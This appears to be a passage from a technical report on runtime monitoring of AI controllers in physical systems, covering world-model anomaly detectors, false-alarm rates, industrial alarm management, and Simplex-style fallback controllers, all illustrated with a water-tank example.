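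They also simulated a robot arm that picks up a box, with 1,500 calibration runs. Moving the range of the box's starting positions by 1 centimetre in each of two directions gave an ε of 0.051 for the simplest form of the method. The method can handle that shift when the target is 80%, but at 99% the same shift would leave no finite tolerance. Using the method also requires knowing ε, which they estimated from hundreds of runs under the new conditions. Those runs would not be available when a hose has just started running.

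### Experiments with robots

Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 involve robots with cameras. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that learned monitors are hard to avoid for such systems. A program that guards a self-driving car, for example, has to perceive other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding such a guard with simpler or different ones, and they consider proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

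Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built something close to a model monitor. A technician over 7,000 miles away steers their two-armed robot as it plugs in cables in a data centre. An existing NVIDIA network compresses images from the robot's gripper cameras. The world model uses a short history of these images, the robot's measurements of its body, and its commands to predict a probability distribution for the next compressed images. The team trained it only on normal runs.

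The researchers compared several scores, including the *prediction error*, which is the size of the residual, and the *uncertainty*, which is the average spread of the predicted distribution. They smoothed each score over time, took its highest value in the run, and counted the run as an anomaly if that value exceeded a conformal threshold set at 85%.

| Score | Failed runs detected | Normal runs passed |
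|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| World model's prediction error | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Improbability under a learned distribution of normal data | 91.3% | 86.8% |
| Error in reconstructing the current input | 45.8% | 80.6% |
| Smoothness of the movement | 25.3% | 64.7% |
| Random numbers | 25.7% | 55.3% |

The world-model scores raised a false alarm on about one normal run in eight. All of these figures rest on very little data. Only nine runs failed, mostly because of dropped cables, so the gap between the two world-model scores is less than one run. The researchers averaged over 32 splits of the normal runs, each with seven runs for calibration and seven for testing. At 85% with seven calibration runs, the rank formula gives the seventh smallest score, which is the largest.

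Ward and colleagues suspect that uncertainty did better because a forecast can be right by luck even in an unfamiliar situation. But the uncertainty score measures how unfamiliar the recent past is to the network, without comparing the forecast with what happened next. If the network's forecast for the tank is wrong but its uncertainty is low, only the residual will show the error, so it seems unwise to drop the residual based on nine failures.

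In one failed run, the uncertainty score rose quickly when the robot started to unplug a cable that was already in place, before the robot dropped it. The score had also risen during earlier attempts to grab a cable, which were harmless but rare in the training data. It returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view, so an operator who looked at the display a little late would have seen nothing wrong.

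In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block, the same method generally gave higher scores when the block changed colour and when its friction fell. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change, such as a different background colour, may trigger a false alarm. A new coat of paint might similarly trigger a false alarm from a camera-based monitor for the tank.

An alarm that only flags something as unfamiliar gives little help in choosing a response. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting et al., 2026) therefore trains two world models for a robot that reads industrial gauges, one on successful inspections and the other on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. Each model has its own conformal threshold. A video that fits only the first model counts as a success, one that fits only the second counts as a known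 failure, and one that fits neither counts as an anomaly. For the tank, the second model could be trained on recordings with a hose running, so that a match would prompt the operator to look for a hose.

Ho and colleagues trained each model on only 14 videos and tested the system on 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 anomalies, including glare and blur. They report over 90% accuracy in telling the three apart, and the system did so sooner than a human observer.

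Such results may not carry over to longer tasks. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) adapted this method and several others to three sets of simulated household and tabletop tasks. Their own detector uses a world model to predict, in compressed form, the effect of the robot's next actions. A second network, trained on runs labelled only as successes or failures, turns the sequence of predictions into a failure score. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for this score that varies over the run.

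The next table gives the *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing scores 0.50.

| What the detector uses | Trained on failures? | About 250 steps | About 1,500 steps | About 8,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and planned actions | No | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Unfamiliarity of the run | No | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
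| Video world model of Ho and colleagues, successes only | No | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Internal signals of the robot's controller | Yes | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| World-model predictions of Zhang and colleagues | Yes | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

On the longest tasks, the detectors trained only on successes did little better than guessing. This is discouraging for model monitors, because their designers cannot collect examples of every way the world might depart from the model. However, a robot can also fail while the world behaves exactly as predicted, for example by aiming badly at a cup, and we should not expect a detector of unfamiliar physics to catch such failures.

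The figures also somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because the researchers chose each method's false alarm setting to maximize balanced accuracy. The setting chosen for their own detector on the longest tasks allowed false alarms on 20% of successful runs.

On real robots, the detector scored between 0.79 and 0.93 at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones (0.5 is guessing), depending on the robot and its controller. A simpler version that assessed each moment separately scored only 0.50 to 0.59. An object on the table may be normal before the robot tries to lift it and a sign of failure afterwards, so the detector needs to use earlier observations.

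A learned detector can become much less accurate when the controller changes. A detector trained on data from a controller called π0.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on another called ACT, but one trained on ACT reached only 0.52 on π0.5, which is close to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from its mistakes, and that a detector trained without examples of recovery may classify one as a failure. The tank's equations still hold when the controller changes, because a given flow raises the water level in the same way whichever controller sets it. A team that regularly updates its AI controller would have to retest a learned detector after each update.

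Combining signals can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its controller's proposed actions are also widely scattered. It still predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm on either signal gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. It may be the better choice when a failure could injure someone.

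None of these robots had a safety certificate, so the experiments measured how well a monitor predicts task failures, not how well it detects broken assumptions. Similar methods might work for software agents, using a world model that predicts what each command will return, but published tests are hard to find.

### Checking the system's picture of its surroundings

A self-driving car maintains a continually updated model of its surroundings, including nearby vehicles, pedestrians and lanes. Any proof that its next action is safe depends on this model. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, propose that the system check the model by using it to predict what the sensors should report next, instead of rebuilding it from each camera frame.

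If the prediction error is small, the world is evolving as expected, and the system updates its picture. A large error is a *surprise*. Either a sensor or its software is wrong, or the world has changed unexpectedly, perhaps because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. In the first case the system should ignore or repair the input, and in the second it has to revise its picture. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that an error in one sensor, or one group of related sensors, points to a sensor fault, while errors in many sensors point to a change in the world.

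Jha and colleagues illustrate the need for such monitoring with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its sensors first detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other categories. With each change, it stopped using the object's earlier movements to predict a path, and it never correctly predicted where the victim was going. A system that compared each new classification with its existing model of the scene would have had evidence against the changes.

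The proposal is conceptual, with no mathematics or case study. It also doesn't cover systematic errors that cause no surprise, which the safety argument has to deal with separately, as *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) notes in summarising the work. For example, if the tank's sensor sticks at 5.0 litres while the pumps are off, the model also predicts 5.0, and a running hose goes unnoticed.

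Scores that measure how unfamiliar an input is do not fill this gap. Jha and colleagues think using them is prudent but give them little weight in a safety argument, because changing a few pixels can often defeat them.

### Keeping a frozen reference

The system must update its estimate of the water level after each small error, because the level changes. But it is a problem if the system also updates its description of *how* the level changes, using the data that the monitor is supposed to check.

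Suppose the tank's learned model includes an estimate of unexplained inflow, initially zero. Each second, the model corrects this estimate by a tenth of the latest residual. A hose begins to trickle into the tank, and its flow grows by 0.001 litre per second every second. Ignoring sensor noise, the estimate lags behind the hose's flow by at most 0.01 litre per second. The residual therefore never exceeds 0.01 litre, far below the tolerance of 0.14, so the alarm never sounds. After ten minutes the hose is adding 0.6 litre per second, and a controller that follows its original rule can overfill the tank by half a litre.

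The updated model accurately describes the tank with the hose and could be useful to a controller, but the certificate covers a tank without a hose. The monitor should therefore keep a frozen copy of the certificate's model and compare the readings with that. In this example, the frozen model's residual equals the hose's flow, so the residual passes 0.14 litre after 141 seconds.

The tolerance needs to be frozen too. If the monitor keeps recalculating it from the latest 999 errors, a slowly growing fault will raise the tolerance along with the errors, and about 1% of forecasts will exceed the tolerance whether or not a hose is running.

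One-second forecasts from a frozen model can still miss a slow, steady leak, so the monitor should also forecast a few minutes ahead or add up the residuals with Page's test.

When a model is frozen, harmless changes in the system also accumulate. Pumps wear, lenses get dirty and the light changes with the seasons, until the frozen model raises alarms about a safe system. For this reason, Ward and colleagues call for adaptive calibration or refitting in long deployments, and Ho and colleagues warn that old thresholds give misleading detection rates if they aren't recalibrated. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss learning methods that revise a world model as new data arrive.

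Engineers can refit the model and still keep a frozen reference if they replace the reference deliberately. For the tank, a technician would first check the level with a dipstick and look for hoses, so that the new model is not fitted to data from an existing fault. The engineers would then fit the new model and compare it with both the original and the last one, because many small replacements can add up to a large change. They would also set a new tolerance from fresh calibration runs. The verifier would have to prove the certificate again for the new model before the monitor starts using it.

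## Turning anomalies into alarms that people can use

Detecting an anomaly protects nobody until a person or a fallback controller responds to it. ARIA lists run-time monitoring among its interface tools, and Ammann wants those tools to show people the decisions they need to make. A monitor for the tank therefore has to turn its residuals into alarms an operator can act on.

Take the hose that adds 0.5 litre per second while the controller fills the tank at the same rate, starting from 3 litres. After one second the tank holds 4 litres and the monitor has found an anomaly. The message "residual 0.5, limit 0.2" would be accurate, but only someone who knew the proof could use it. The operator needs to know four things:

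- which assumption failed (the level is rising 0.5 litre per second faster than the pumps can explain)
- whether the certificate depended on it (yes, because the proof allows no inflow except from the pumps)
- how much time remains (at the present rates, the tank will be full in 6 seconds)
- what to do (stop filling, drain the tank and look for another source of water).

If the monitor calculates the time from the certified model, which leaves out the hose, it gets 12 seconds instead of the correct 6. The monitor has to add the unexplained inflow to its forecast.

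Six seconds is too little time for a person to find the hose, so a tank this small needs an automatic fallback. With the same pumps and hose, a 10,000-litre tank holding 4,000 litres would take 100 minutes to fill, which gives someone plenty of time to turn off the tap.

Some anomalies should not become alarms. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Safety Centre of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), describes an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. The harmless leak in the bottom of the tank, for example, should only be logged.

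### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a real departure from the model occurs once in 1,000 days. The monitor catches 95% of these departures but also raises one false alarm a day. Over 1,000 days it produces 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real. An operator who investigated every alarm would spend nearly three years, on average, checking one a day before finding a real departure.

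In general, if departures occur at rate r, the monitor detects a fraction d of them, and false alarms occur at rate f, then the share of alarms that are real is

rd / (rd + f)

Better detection would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught every departure, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate matters far more. For half the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall to about one false alarm every 1,050 days.

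The share of alarms that are real determines how much effort is worth spending on each one. If a flood would cost £10,000 and a response would prevent it, responding to an alarm is worth less than £10 when the alarm has a 1 in 1,050 chance of being real, and £2,500 when the chance is 1 in 4.

The table shows two remedies applied to the tank, with Page's two cumulative sums as the monitor. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the monitor still catches 95% of departures and that random noise causes all the false alarms.

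| Change to the monitor | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Extra delay for a leak of 0.005 litre per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 a day | 1 in 1,050 | none |
| Log water losses instead of raising an alarm | 1 every 2 days | 1 in 530 | none |
| Raise the alarm threshold | 1 a year | 1 in 4 | about 45 seconds |
| Both | 1 every 2 years | 2 in 5 | about 45 seconds |

Logging water losses is a simple case of ranking anomalies by their relevance to the proof. Ranking helps little here because the tank can go wrong in only two directions. It could help much more on a power grid, where most measured quantities may not affect the proof. If only one false alarm in 20 concerned something the proof depends on, ranking alone would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1 in 1,050 to 1 in 54. Ranking adds no delay, but it relies on a complete list of the proof's assumptions. If the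 list omits one, an anomaly that violates it will be logged without an alarm and go unread until the following week.

Another remedy is to wait for confirmation. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a monitor that acts only when two speed sensors disagree by too much three times in a row. For the tank, checking each residual alone against three standard deviations raises 233 false alarms a day. Requiring three residuals in a row to exceed that limit cuts this to about one every 590 days. A hose adding 0.5 litre per second is so conspicuous that confirmation delays the alarm by only 2 seconds. But the average time to catch the slow leak of 0.005 litre per second would rise from 155 seconds to about 44 days.

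The benefit also depends on the errors being independent. If a sensor that has just given a bad reading has a 50% chance of giving another, runs of three bad readings are still a quarter as common as single ones, and 58 false alarms a day remain.

A monitor can also have separate thresholds for notice and action. In another of Schwenger's examples, the monitor issues a warning when an aircraft strays too far from the direct route between waypoints, and an error once this has happened more than ten times. The tank's monitor could show a notice at the threshold that gives one false alarm a day, and sound an alarm at the threshold that gives one a year. The slow leak would then produce a notice after about 72 seconds and an alarm after about 2 minutes. There would still be about 1,050 false notices for every real one, so notices should make no noise and need no reply. Requiring someone to investigate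 each one would bring back the original problem.

None of this removes false alarms that have a lasting physical cause. If a technician hosing down the outside of the tank splashes a sensor, it may give odd readings for several minutes, which will pass any confirmation test. To handle such cases, the monitor has to identify the source of the anomaly.

### Finding the cause

With only one level sensor, an unexplained rise in the reading could come from a hose, a faulty pump or a faulty sensor. If we add a second level sensor, B, beside the original one, A, and a meter on the pipe to measure the flow the pumps actually deliver, the monitor has three residuals. It calculates them by subtracting the commanded flow from the change in each level sensor's reading and from the flow the meter measures.

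The next table gives these residuals in litres per second, ignoring measurement error.

| Cause | Sensor A | Sensor B | Flow meter | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hose adds 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | Drain with the pumps and find the hose |
| A pump delivers 0.5 too much | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Close the pump's valve by hand |
| Sensor A sticks while the tank fills at 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | Rely on sensor B |
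| The flow meter reads 0.5 too high | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | Replace the meter, with no need to hurry |

Both the pattern and the sizes of the anomalies help identify their causes. If both level sensors show an extra 0.5 and the meter shows an extra 0.2, a pump fault explains 0.2 and something else, probably a hose, is adding the other 0.3.

Some causes still look alike. A power surge that makes both level sensors drift upwards at the same rate produces the same residuals as a hose. It is safer to assume the hose until somebody has checked, because treating a real hose as a sensor fault could flood the room.

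Slow drift is harder to trace to its source. Suppose sensor A creeps upwards by 0.01 litre a minute. After half an hour the two sensors disagree by 0.3 litre, more than their combined error of 0.2 allows, so one of them must be wrong. The flow meter can't show which, because even if it is accurate to 0.01 litre per second, its error could add up to 18 litres in half an hour. An operator with a dipstick could find out which sensor is wrong in a minute.

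Comparing different kinds of sensor can bring in new assumptions. Schwenger points out that an aircraft's barometer measures pressure, so checking it against a sonic altimeter requires the pressure and temperature at sea level. If those figures are out of date, two working sensors will appear to disagree.

A serious fault can go unnoticed when related readings aren't compared. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. An alarm triggered by a mismatch between a flow meter on that pipe and the valve's displayed position would have exposed the contradiction, provided that the operators noticed the alarm.

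### Too many alarms at once

The operators at Milford Haven might well have missed an anomaly alarm. According to HSE, too many alarms made their response to the emergency less effective, and their screens gave no overview of the process. They also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, publishes the best-known guide to preventing such overload, *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition and known as EEMUA 191. The American standard is ISA 18.2 and the international one is IEC 62682, which HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists as good practice. IChemE Safety Centre summarised the targets from the guide and both standards in 2021, before the latest edition of EEMUA 191. The table shows some of the targets for one operator's console.

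| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Largest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms left standing for a long time, such as 24 hours | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | under 1% | over 5% |

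An *alarm flood* begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target average of one alarm every ten minutes gives an operator time to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. The guidance also recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. These figures are for large process plants with central control rooms, so other industries would have to adjust them.

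One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, so 144 monitors like the tank's, each raising one false alarm a day, would use up the whole allowance. A plant with only a few such monitors could meet every target in the table while nearly all its model alarms were false. Designers of model monitors therefore need a target for the share of alarms that are real as well as one for the total.

One fault can also cause a flood of alarms. In the tank, a pump that delivers too much disturbs all three residuals, and in a large plant the same fault might disturb hundreds. If the monitor raised a separate alarm for each, the operator would have to work out that they had a common cause. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators are likely to abandon a badly performing alarm system during an upset and look for the cause in some other way. A monitor that can diagnose the fault from the pattern of residuals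 can replace these alarms with one that identifies the pump.

### Silence during the 2003 blackout

Before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, the problem at FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, was an absence of alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, traces the start of the blackout to that region.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The system had no way of alerting operators to the failure, and for more than an hour nobody in the control room noticed. A neighbouring company telephoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of the event. Its operators relied on outdated information and discounted what callers told them about the growing problems.

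The company's computer staff knew more because automatic messages had told them about the failing computers. At 15:08 they restarted the main one. Their checks showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed it. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

MISO, the regional coordinator that might have warned FirstEnergy, had lost its own view of the grid. An analyst had repaired MISO's state estimator but forgotten to restart its automatic runs. When someone restarted them at about 14:40, the estimator's model still showed a second failed line as working, so it did not fit the readings.

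At 15:09, an engineer told the MISO operator that this line appeared to be the problem. The operator replied, wrongly, that the line was in service. The engineer kept trying to fit the readings to a network that included it until about 15:29, when the operator phoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that the line was out of service. The engineer had identified the right cause from the mismatch, and a phone call 20 minutes earlier would have confirmed it.

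Without a working estimator, MISO could not test whether the grid would survive the loss of another line. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, by about 15:46 the only possible way to avert the blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

Both failures are fairly easy to fix. Alarm systems often let an operator *shelve* an alarm, which silences it for a limited time and restores it automatically. If MISO had put a one-hour limit on the pause in automatic runs, the estimator would have been running again by about 14:00, just before the second line failed. With a run every five minutes, a new mismatch would have appeared almost at once.

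At FirstEnergy, checking that the programs were running missed the fault, so the whole path from sensor to operator should be tested. The tank's monitor could display the time of its last completed check. Once a shift, it could also add half a litre to a copy of the readings and confirm that the alarm sounds in the control room.

### Using AI to sort alarms and advise operators

People still do most of this work. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that process plants rely heavily on operators to recover from faults, especially those the designers did not plan for. AI decision support for power grids is "still in its infancy", according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). GridOptions, one of the first such tools in a control room, offers operators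 several plans for relieving an overloaded line and lets them choose.

Automation can make the operator's job harder in one respect. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, point out that operators who have had little to do for long periods suddenly become critical when the automatic system fails. They tested several kinds of help on 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had neither filtered alarms nor AI advice. A second had less important alarms filtered out, a third also had its procedures on screen, and a fourth had all this plus an AI system that detected the fault early and suggested recovery steps.

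In two scenarios with few alarms, the group with AI advice reacted and recovered faster than the group without it, and faced fewer alarms. In a third scenario, with an alarm flood, the advice made no significant difference to errors or to how long people kept the reactor under control. Filtering the alarms reduced errors in the flood, but this was one of about 30 comparisons between the two groups, and its p-value was not far below the usual threshold for significance. The volunteers were also not experienced operators. Still, the advice helped least in the alarm flood, when people most needed help, which is a reason to reduce the number of alarms before adding an AI adviser.

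Experiments like this would test ARIA's interface tools better than the user reviews it planned. The reviewers in ARIA's call were other teams in the programme, who are unlikely to experience three years of false alarms.

AI can also filter alarms directly. Hospitals have a similar problem with false alarms from heart monitors. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes a system that keeps, suppresses or defers each alarm. In the benchmark used to test it, 71% of alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm were false. The system removed 74.8% of the false alarms and silenced 1.5% of the genuine ones. At those rates, the share of remaining alarms that are genuine would rise from 29% to about 61%.

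Syed and Yasaei also guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the *suppressed* alarms are genuine, assuming that the alarms are independent. That guarantee would be worthless for the tank, because only one in 1,050 of its alarms is real and a filter that suppressed them all would still meet the limit.

The tank's filter must have a limit on the share of *genuine* alarms it suppresses. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 5%, engineers would have to test the filter on 59 genuine alarms without it suppressing any. If there is one departure every 1,000 days, collecting that many alarms would take more than 160 years. Engineers could create departures on purpose, for example by running a hose, but the result would cover only the kinds they thought of.

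Another approach limits when a language model can report a problem. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a detector for attacks on industrial systems that compares the plant with a simulation (a *digital twin*). The detector calls the language model only after simple rules have flagged something, and discards any report that is physically inconsistent. In a run of 1,400 time windows with four attacks, it raised no false alarms outside the attacks, while an ordinary anomaly detector wrongly flagged 273 windows. This is encouraging, but 1,400 windows are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the windows were independent, the true rate could be 0.2%, which for a check every second would mean about 185 false alarms a day.

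Language models could also rank alarms by importance or discard repeats caused by a sensor fault that operators already know about. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) suggests both uses but says they need more field testing.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, go further and let AI agents choose the response. Their simulated chemical plant has 22 alarms and separate safety systems that the agents cannot bypass. Without agents, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With agents whose proposals had to pass a check before execution, that number fell to between 5 and 8 for three of the four small language models tested.

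The fourth and weakest model had 13 stops with no check. Fixed rules about which actions were permissible reduced that to 7, but having another language model judge the proposals raised it to 15.

One of the checks simulated each proposed action on a digital twin before it was carried out. In these tests the twin used exactly the same equations as the plant. An operator no longer has that match when a model monitor raises an alarm. A simulation of the certified tank would leave out the hose, so a flow that passes the check could make the real tank overflow. An AI adviser therefore needs the monitor's diagnosis so that it can add the hose to its simulation before recommending anything.

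## Handing control to a fallback when the model fails

When the tank's monitor raises an alarm, switching off the AI controller does not make the tank safe. The pumps hold their last flow until a new command arrives, so a tank filling at 0.9 litre per second keeps filling. Even if somebody stops the pumps, a hose running at 0.3 litre per second still adds 3 litres in ten seconds, so something has to drain the tank.

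Mitsch and Platzer contrast physical systems with ordinary software, where a program can stop at the first error and let the surrounding code handle it. A physical system keeps moving when nobody controls it, and "there is no way of reverting time". An aircraft in flight, for example, can't safely be switched off. Such systems need a second controller ready to take over and a rule for when it should.

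### The Simplex architecture

The standard arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines an unverified high-performance controller with a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a switch selects which one is in control. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely on critical systems, and engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

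The fallback does not have to do the main controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. A fallback that can only drain the tank is good enough, even though it would be unsuitable for normal operation.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A simple test then checks in one pass whether its output is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program does the sorting. The result is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program, and it is usually quick.

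Controllers are harder to check, because one often cannot tell whether a command is correct. Sha instead lets a command through if the fallback could still keep the system stable after the command is carried out. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on that of the 747, which airlines had used for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

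For the tank, this check is the rule u ≤ 9.9 − y, which relies on the same model as the proof. To protect against a bad model, the switch must also hand over control when the model monitor raises an alarm.

### Checking plans during operation

Verifying a fallback in advance can be difficult. When a system's equations and limits are linear, a standard calculation produces both the fallback and the switching rule, but non-linear systems have no equally direct method. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore allow both controllers to be unverified and check their plans as the system runs. Each step goes as follows:

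1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback adds further commands that should keep the system safe afterwards.
3. A checker simulates the whole sequence, with the last command repeated forever. If the model includes disturbances, the checker computes every state they could lead to.
4. If all these states are safe, the checker stores the sequence in place of the previous one. If not, or if the calculation takes too long, it keeps the previous one.
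5. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence and moves on to the next.

Suppose the tank's sensor reads 9.0 and the controller proposes a flow of 0.9. The fallback adds "then stop the pumps" to the plan. The level can reach at most 10 litres, so the plan passes. If the controller then proposes another 0.5 litre, the new plan fails, and the system carries out the rest of the old plan by stopping the pumps.

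Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system always has a safe plan, even if both controllers output nonsense. It starts with a safe plan, and at every step it either continues that plan or replaces it with another that the checker has approved. They also prove that the fallback will never take over from a main controller whose commands always leave a safe plan available, provided that the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists and the checker accepts it.

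Tests of the design used simulated F-16 fighters that started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The fallback used neural networks intended to avoid one other aircraft. The checker required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

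With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent everyone on long detours. The checker allowed much more direct routes.

Under the 2025 call for proposals from Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, the software teams might package neural networks "in a black-box simplex architecture" if they had capacity. They would need high assurance that the package computes exactly the verified function.

The checks need an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues do not find this overly burdensome, since conventional control theory needs one too. But when a model monitor raises an alarm, the model that has just failed is the one the checker used to approve the stored plan. In the example, that plan is to stop the pumps, and the hose then floods the room.

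One remedy is to give the checker a wider model than the main certificate uses. If the checker allows for an unexplained inflow of up to 0.3 litre per second, it will accept only plans that end by draining at least that much, so it will reject any plan that ends with the pumps stopped.

### What a fallback can recover from

Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about recovery. They define a fallback as any controller whose commands always pass the check applied to the main controller's commands.

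By the theorem about bad commands, if the invariant holds now and the main controller proposes a forbidden command, the fallback can substitute its own and the invariant will still hold after the next step. For example, the tank's rule forbids a flow of 0.9 when the reading is 9.5. The forbidden command never reaches the pumps, so there is nothing to undo. The fallback drains a litre instead, and the level falls to 8.6 at most.

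Their theorem about departures of the physical world from the model gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose one step passes the model monitor and the next fails. The invariant would still hold if the fallback had taken over at the start of the failed step and the physics had followed the model from then on. But the monitor detects a departure only from its effects at the end of the failed step, which is too late for the fallback to take over at the start. The hose that set off the alarm is also probably still running, so the physics will not follow the model.

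If the tank was nearly full, water may have spilled before the alarm. The theorem correctly implies that draining one second earlier would have kept the tank safe, but an alarm after the spill is too late to prevent it.

A guarantee of recovery must therefore also assume a limit on how far the world can depart from the model. Without that limit, the guarantee would have to cover cases such as somebody emptying a bucket into a nearly full tank, where no controller could prevent the overflow.

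The fallback's own safety proof also rests on a model. If this is the same model that the main controller's proof uses, one alarm undermines both proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way round this in their example of a self-driving car. The backup system has its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings, and it has to maintain only a smaller core of safety requirements. There can be several levels of backup. The tank might have these:

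| Controller | What it has to do | What its proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller | Keep a useful amount of water in the tank, never above 10 litres | No inflow except from the pumps, a sensor accurate to 0.1 litre, commands that arrive on time |
| Draining at the full rate | Keep the level at or below 10 litres | Unexplained inflow of at most 0.3 litre per second, a working drain pump |
| Overflow pipe just below the brim | Keep the level at or below 10 litres | A pipe that is clear and wide enough |

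The draining controller never reads the level sensor, so a broken sensor cannot affect it once it has taken over. This simple design works only because an empty tank is harmless. If the water cooled a machine, the fallback would have to keep the level between two limits, which would require a reliable sensor.

### How much room the tank needs

The level can go on rising between the start of a departure and the moment when the fallback takes effect, so the AI controller has to leave room for the extra water. Suppose that an unmodelled inflow can be up to 0.3 litre per second. The monitor takes 2 seconds to detect it, the fallback takes 2 seconds to act, and the sensor may read 0.1 litre too low. A conservative margin is

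0.3 × (2 + 2) + 0.1 = 1.3 litres

The designers must therefore prove, using the original model, that the AI controller keeps the measured level at or below 8.7 litres. The true level without the hose is then at most 8.8 litres. The hose adds at most 1.2 litres before the fallback acts, so the level reaches at most 10 litres. The fallback drains 1 litre per second, so from then on the level falls by at least 0.7 litre per second.

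The next table shows what happens if the monitor is faster or slower and everything else stays the same.

| Time to detect the hose | Margin | Highest permitted reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.0 litre | 9.0 litres |
| 2 seconds | 1.3 litres | 8.7 litres |
| 5 seconds | 2.2 litres | 7.8 litres |
| 10 seconds | 3.7 litres | 6.3 litres |
| 30 seconds | 9.7 litres | 0.3 litre |

Each extra second of detection time reduces usable capacity by 0.3 litre, so waiting for three bad readings in a row, which delays the alarm by 2 seconds, reduces it by 0.6 litre. Triggering the alarm sooner recovers that capacity but causes more false alarms, each of which now empties the tank unnecessarily.

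Slow leaks take longer to detect but add less water. The rolling check, which carries a range of possible levels forward from one reading to the next, catches a leak of 0.05 litre per second within 9 seconds. The fallback takes 2 more seconds, so the leak adds up to 0.55 litre, well below the 1.2 litres allowed. The designer has to look for the inflow that adds the most water before the fallback acts, which may not be the one that takes longest to detect.

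The calculation also assumes that the AI controller keeps to its limit until the handover is complete. If the pumps held their last flow for those 2 seconds instead of taking a new command after 1 second, up to a litre more could enter the tank.

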